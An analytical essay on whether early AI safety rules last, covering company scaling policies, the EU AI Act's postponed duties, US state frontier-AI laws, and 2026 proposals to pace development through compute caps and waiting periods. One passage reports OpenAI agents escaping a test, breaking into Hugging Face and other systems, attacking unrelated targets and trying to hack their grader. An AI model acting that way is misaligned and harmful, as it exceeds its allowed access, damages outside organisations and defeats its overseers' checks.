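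The NIH guidelines survived an early commercial race, but they didn't restrain all the competitors equally. Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes the race to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work. A Harvard group had to take its human insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech, a new company, won with a gene assembled from chemicals, which was largely exempt from the restrictions.

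### What companies promised in 2023

Anthropic wrote the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled the policy's "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level described abilities that would make a model more dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, the company called this pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

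In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge a model's danger as if other companies' advanced models did not exist, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. It said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

The format spread quickly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write one. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish theirs. But the British government was already asking developers for such policies in 2023. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, was also promoting the idea and advised Anthropic on its text. Without Anthropic, other companies would probably have published something similar not much later, though perhaps without such an explicit promise to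 stop.

### OpenAI's allowance for rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the "Critical" threshold until it had specified the safeguards required.

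The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. This is true of some misuse, because a criminal will use whichever model refuses least, but much less true of a model escaping its developer's control, because each additional escaped model adds to the danger.

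The clause also ties a careful company's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 40. If the conditions hold, OpenAI could drop to 41. If another company then releases one at 20, the minimum falls to 21. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this decline, but each company judges only its own step, and several small steps can add up to a large one. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this kind of adjustment.

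### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone

Anthropic expected to revise its policy and said so in the first version. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records eight revisions by July 2026. These five bear most on whether the early commitments lasted:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; early signs of self-replication lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Frequent tests were rushed; the ability seemed less dangerous at that level than first thought |
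| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main risk came from users |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause whatever rivals do | The least careful developers would set the pace |
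| 3.4, July 2026 | Help from AI that merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count as "dramatic acceleration" | Progress might then continue at a constant rate |

Several of these changes came shortly before the original rule would have applied. Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level's tests within two months of first activating its level 3 safeguards, and relaxed the rule on insiders in the month it activated them. It narrowed the acceleration threshold three months before telling investors that it might soon reach the threshold. This timing looks like erosion, but it may instead be that people find a rule's faults when they are about to apply it, because that is when they study it most closely. The reasons for the 2024 changes seem sound, and Anthropic also admitted when it made them that it had completed one set of tests three days late and left basic techniques out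 of others.

Unlike earlier changes, the February 2026 change removed the main commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet.

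Anthropic gave three reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but uncertain results were weak evidence that they should.

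The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

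The promise therefore failed largely for the reason that models of racing predict. But Anthropic gave it up because of what it expected competition to do, and concedes in the policy that the feared situation, in which one developer pauses while reckless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". It rejected the alternative of defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, as contrary to the policy's spirit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new version as giving up on hard commitments, but still thinks it better to withdraw them openly than to break them quietly later.

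The policy that replaced the promise depends on Anthropic's position in the race. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If rivals are close and careless, it doesn't promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. This resembles the leader's strategy in the 2013 race model, in which close races are the most dangerous.

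The early policy still had an effect while it was in force. Anthropic says that having to meet its level 3 standard led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The 2026 version promises to maintain or improve these protections. The company also replaced some binding rules with public goals that it grades itself on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that searches for ways around its biological weapons filters. Goals that a company sets for itself can speed up work it already wants to do, but they are unlikely to make it give up a lead.

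### When the commitments were tested

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had Critical cybersecurity abilities, and it paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). OpenAI, a leading developer, paused this work in the middle of a race because of its early written promise to halt development in such a case.

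Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. By the time of the announcement, it had paused about two weeks of training for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. It had also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they need by roughly 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

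OpenAI kept a commitment that put it at a disadvantage, but only for weeks, and it decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the changes to Astra's abilities and to the July breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Competition could still influence the rewritten framework.

The breach also showed that having a rule doesn't ensure that anyone applies it. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team that same month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI kept the framework after disbanding the team that was supposed to carry it out.

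Anthropic has done more than its revised policy requires. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to take such steps alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A day's share price is weak evidence of the long-run cost, but a pause on release, at least, need not alarm investors. But rivals and governments can't plan around restraint that a company may end whenever it likes, so a promise would have been more useful to them.

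### Europe's postponed duties

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and gave companies time to prepare. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses loan applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers would have to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that their systems complied.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, which Euronews (2025) described as a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. The EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. The duties for these uses now begin on 2 December 2027, after a 16-month delay. Those for AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery begin on 2 August 2028, after a one-year delay.

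The official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. The law firm Cooley explains that companies therefore couldn't be sure how to demonstrate compliance. The EU institutions' announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, says the postponement gives time to put standards and support in place. The lack of standards is a real problem, but the official reason doesn't explain why they were late or rule out that firms' complaints about cost made a delay more attractive.

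The EU tightened other parts of the Act at the same time. It banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the date the bans took effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the package also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most capable models. The EU did not postpone the duties for developers of those models, which had applied since August 2025.

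The delay may still have lasting effects. Under the Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives firms 16 more months to sell systems that may remain exempt.

Each prediction fits part of this history. The Act's structure survived, and the office that enforces it gained power. But the Act's most burdensome duties, which legislators had agreed on two years earlier, did not survive to their starting date.

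### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

In the United States, states have passed the main laws on frontier AI. The first attempt, California's SB 1047, failed after the legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down fully, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

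Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach centred on transparency.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It kept the earlier bill's published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports and threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and it gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

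New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law, but kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from January 2027 large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

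Illinois enacted another part of the vetoed bill. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Legislators enacted much of SB 1047 within two years of its defeat. Its requirements that companies disclose information spread most easily. None of the three laws kept its general ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, though some federal bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. A failed proposal can therefore have a lasting effect by giving later legislators a text to cut or expand.

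The state laws also preserve part of what companies began voluntarily. Anthropic says the principles behind its own and similar policies helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that explains how it meets such legal requirements. Companies that had already written frameworks had little reason to fight a law that required one, and the law made it harder for any of them to abandon theirs.

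But the California law constrains the form of a framework more than its content. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, but can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic met its legal duties through a separate document and remained free to withdraw its promise to pause, which it did less than two months after the law took effect.

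### Which rules lasted

| Rule | Who had to follow it | Cost of following it | Staff to run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some DNA experiments | Everyone, by request | Months of delay | None at first | Held for seven months, then gave way to guidelines |
| NIH guidelines | Institutions with NIH funding | Moderate, then low | NIH and local committees | Still in force, much looser |
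| Anthropic's promise to pause | One company | Possibly its place in the lead | The company's own | Withdrawn after 29 months |
| Published safety frameworks | Volunteers, then large developers by law | Low | The companies' own, then state officials | Spread and became law |
| EU high-risk duties | Every provider in the EU market | High | Regulators, but with unfinished standards | Postponed before they applied |
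| State disclosure laws | All large developers | Low | State officials | In force, or due in 2027 |

Compliance cost fits the results best. Rules that were cheap to follow spread, while expensive ones were withdrawn or postponed. Binding every competitor helps, because no firm then loses ground by complying, but the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems even though they applied to every competitor. Firms can object to a cost even when their competitors bear it too.

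Staff seem to matter in a different way, because a staffed institution can't save a particular rule but lets later officials introduce a better one. NIH's committees kept the guidelines in use by adjusting them, and an AI Office that already existed could take on more powers. In Europe, a binding law had to wait because the people writing its technical standards hadn't finished.

Six rules are too few to separate these influences, and most of the laws are too new to have faced much pressure. Rules that are easy to follow may also last because they change little. In a hypothetical comparison, a strict promise that prevents 10 units of harm a year for two and a half years prevents 25 units, while a disclosure law that prevents 2 units a year needs more than 12 years to do as much. If the greatest danger arrives in the third year, neither helps much, because the promise has ended and the law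 only requires disclosure.

A promise to stop is therefore a poor choice for early work unless it also binds rivals. Disclosure rules and staffed offices are better choices, mainly because governments can build on them.

### Rules that fix the wrong thing in place

If path dependence is strong, the mistakes in early rules will last too. The clearest example is the use of training compute to decide which models a law covers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the time this was a sensible stand-in for danger, since the most capable models were trained with the most computing power, and a developer could calculate the figure before training began. SB 1047 used the same threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold still went into SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The EU chose a lower one,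 presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks.

Both thresholds are becoming less reliable indicators of how dangerous a model is. At the slow end of the range Barnett cites, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Reasoning models make the thresholds less reliable still, because much of their ability comes from computing power used while they answer.

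In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as six operations times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step) times the amount of text the model learns from. For R1's base model that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

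Newsom had made much the same objection when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed a law with the same threshold. The error is less serious for disclosure laws aimed at the leading companies, whose largest models will exceed the threshold anyway. It matters more if a law is meant to cover every dangerous model, because the ones it misses come from developers who follow a year or two behind with cheaper methods.

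Legislators foresaw some of this. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. California requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. OpenAI's framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so the company can assess a small but dangerous model that a law might not cover.

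Rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken. Anthropic corrected its early mistakes within about a year because it needed nobody else's consent, and for the same reason it could withdraw its promise to pause. The people a rule binds usually know most about its faults and gain most from weakening it. In the DNA case, the researchers who asked for looser guidelines turned out to be right that the danger was smaller than feared, but in 1978 an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether they were right or just impatient.

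Parson's proposed adjustable rules would reduce this problem if officials could change only the technical details and the underlying duty were hard to remove. For example, a law could require independent testing of any model defined as dangerous, and leave the definition to an expert body that must publish its reasons. The EU's arrangement for its compute threshold comes close to this. Such a design works only if the body has enough staff to keep up and doesn't come to rely mainly on the companies it regulates for expertise.

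## What the 2026 attempts to slow the race have achieved

Several people tried to slow the AI race in 2026 to gain more time to influence its outcome. By early December, the heads of some leading developers agreed that AI development should slow down, and Anthropic had delayed parts of its work, but no law yet required anyone to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a mechanism that would let developers pause together | Words |
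| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Incident |
| July | 1,171 employees of frontier companies ask for tools to slow development | Words |
| Mid-September | Amodei proposes a slowdown in three steps, and two rivals welcome it | Words, and a promise by Anthropic |
| September | The White House takes steps to set up an incident hotline with China | Government act |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary promises |
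| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for a law, and Anthropic adopts a short waiting period | Words and voluntary acts |
| 3 December | The White House announces that six companies have accepted deadlines under the Accord | Voluntary promises |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals | Binding only if enacted |

### The breach and the calls to slow down

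In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the breach mattered because the agents were already able to attack real companies and did so without instructions. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

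*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents over the summer, including one into a non-public Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, also appeared in July. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but they didn't say when to use it or how slow to go.

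In his September essay, Amodei went further and proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and evaluators have since started work there.

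In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. If all companies slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays in front. Amodei's interest is a reason to have someone else set and enforce the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Outside evaluators only partly answer this objection, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

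### What companies and governments have done

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments. The "Super Intelligence" in its title is the Trump administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Amodei says the Accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

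None of this slows development, and neither does a hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents. But auditors and a working hotline would both be useful if governments later decided to slow development, and both take time to set up.

Anthropic's measures of 30 November do affect its speed. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it in research to make future models more capable. It has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time such measures gain:

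| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training starts later but with better methods.

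In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait offered by Anthropic absurdly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the offer is like slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Even if AI needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland agrees that the wait is too short but sees some value in practising the technique. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step.

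### What a law might require

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
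5. The law paces the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants the law to let states go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. So although his company leads the race, he is asking for more than self-regulation.

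Congress has not passed a law to slow the race. According to Transformer, all three major proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, and it is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, most of its measures would start at the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers before then unless someone slows its development.

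California might act sooner. On 8 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of their computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research and impose a waiting period, both from April 2027. The bill would cover companies that spent over $1 billion on such research in the previous year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it could slow development meaningfully, though they have advised one of the bill's sponsors. The cap may not survive, because California's earlier laws kept their disclosure rules but lost their strictest requirements.

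### How pacing would work

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack plans that nobody supports and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't follow. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and worries that they will choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

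A rule slows an AI company only if it reduces one of the main inputs to the company's research, which are computing power and the labour of people and AI systems, or makes the company use them less efficiently. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August, describes four ways to do this.

The simplest option is a temporary stop, in which companies would use all their chips to run existing models for customers and none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

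A second option sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. A company might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group would make companies publish the safety work. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would then fund the work alone and have to share the results with its competitors.

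A third option lets companies use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows research most when AI is improving fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to change little, and so has little reason to oppose it.

The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, the final stretch of AI research takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that AI irreversibly takes control. The group thinks a good version of this rule could cut that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The limit would then be roughly 1% per company per month, since three companies running that risk for 18 months would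 together run a risk of about 42%. The group admits that this is enormous. By comparison, American regulators allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. In August, the AI Futures Project considered it the best option in principle. But it relies on assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a government could turn against a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder, but it applies equally to everyone and an auditor can check it. Lifland now prefers this limit to Amodei's capability thresholds. Anthropic's experience supports him, since the company often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold.

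The same difficulty affects a proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and companies would have to shift resources away from that research only after crossing a threshold. This avoids slowing down for a danger that never appears, but it works only if someone can tell in time when the danger does appear.

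In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a limit on research computing power to be about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the limit slows research at once and the waiting period has more effect later.

### Counting the computing power

In November, two members of the AI Futures Project turned the idea of a compute limit into a detailed plan. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose what they use their computing power for and have an independent auditor check it. Companies would then reduce the share that goes to improving capabilities to 15%. An invented example illustrates the shift, though with a slightly looser limit:

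| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To produce these figures, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people would sort the jobs, counting any that helped both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not counted as capabilities research, so outsiders could judge whether it had sorted them honestly.

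A company could cheat by doing research on another firm's chips or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen expect, in the web edition of their proposal, that stronger auditing would keep the error to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which would weaken the limit but not defeat it.

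Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other kind of pacing also needs audited disclosure. Without it, a company could, for example, break a waiting period by using chips that nobody was watching. Even without a law, disclosure could help companies that have made conditional pledges check on each other.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

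Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by a year. They stress that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

A simplified calculation, which is not their own, shows what such an estimate depends on. In their example, capabilities research uses 64% of computing power without pacing, so a 15% cap cuts it to slightly less than a quarter. The next step is to estimate how much this slows research. Parrack suggests that a lab with 3.5 times as much computing power as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast. This is close to a square root, or an exponent a of 0.5 in

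slowdown = (64 ÷ 15)^a

Research would then run at just under half speed, so progress that would have taken 12 months would take about 25, a delay of 13 months. But the exponent is uncertain, and other values give very different delays.

| Exponent a | Research is slower by a factor of | Delay to 12 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 13 months |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 26 months |

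The delay is also proportional to how long the same progress would have taken at full speed. If that progress would have taken six months instead of 12, the cap gains only half as much time. A cap therefore gains the least time if AI is about to improve very quickly, which is when people would most want one.

Research that is officially about safety could also improve capabilities. When the AI Futures Project modelled its 70% and 25% minimums in August, it assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so the effective limit in its model was 10% rather than the official 5%. The project also assumed that the rule began when AI could fully automate software engineering, whereas Larsen and Dean's cap begins in January 2027.

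A cap set as a percentage allows more computing power in absolute terms as companies buy chips. If a company's total computing power tripled each year (an invented rate), then after about 16 months 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one, and the company would be doing as much capabilities research as before the cap. Its research would still be slower than without the cap, but regulators who wanted to keep research below today's level would have to keep lowering the percentage.

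Limiting the growth of computing power would avoid this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. The horizon would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, so it would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. But the model assumes that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, which is the main event a cap is meant to delay.

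The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risks are higher and researchers have better systems to study and work with. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* raises a similar objection to pauses and proposes limits on research computing power that regulators could adjust as AI advances.

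### The China objection

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that loses its lead in AI might never regain it. During the Cold War, the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles. But if better AI builds better AI, the leader improves faster and the gap keeps growing. Brose's company develops military AI, so he has an interest in speed, but his argument rests on the same feedback loop that worries supporters of pacing.

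The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and the political writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts it at six to nine. Much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods, so the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. An American slowdown would slow China a little, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

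Parrack, writing for Forethought, replies that America's main advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers. If an American lab spent some of its lead on safety, it could still match a Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its chips. The United States could also use far more AI in its economy and armed forces. If China had one unit of computing power and put half into research, the United States could match that half and still have

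(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

times as much left for everything else.

A 15% cap could cancel this advantage. By Parrack's figures, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. If the Chinese lab's total is one unit, the capped American lab would have 0.15 × 3.5, or about 0.53 units, for capabilities research, while the Chinese lab, without a cap, might use 0.64. By the square-root rule, the American lab would then do research at about 90% of the Chinese lab's speed, and a six-month lead would last about five years. If China pooled the chips of three such labs, the American lab would work at about half its rival's speed and lose its lead in roughly a year.

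The United States could therefore probably keep its lead through a year under the cap, but pooling would leave little margin. Theft of American models could erase the lead at once, and smuggled chips would shrink the advantage in computing power. The size of that advantage is also uncertain. Wang puts it at about seven to one, while the UN panel's figures for large known clusters imply five to one. Parrack responds to the concern about theft by arguing that companies are not on course to protect their models against a state, and that pacing would give them time to improve their security.

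He also suggests that pacing might not slow progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That is a good argument for Anthropic's short waits, but the time saved can't offset a cap that delays progress by a year.

### One year or many

Lifland wants an agreement with China because he expects safety to require a slowdown much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

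*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out one possible deal. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The paper acknowledges that governments lack the political will for this, and Barnett's work suggests that tracking will become harder as chips spread.

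Amodei wants coordination with China too, but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

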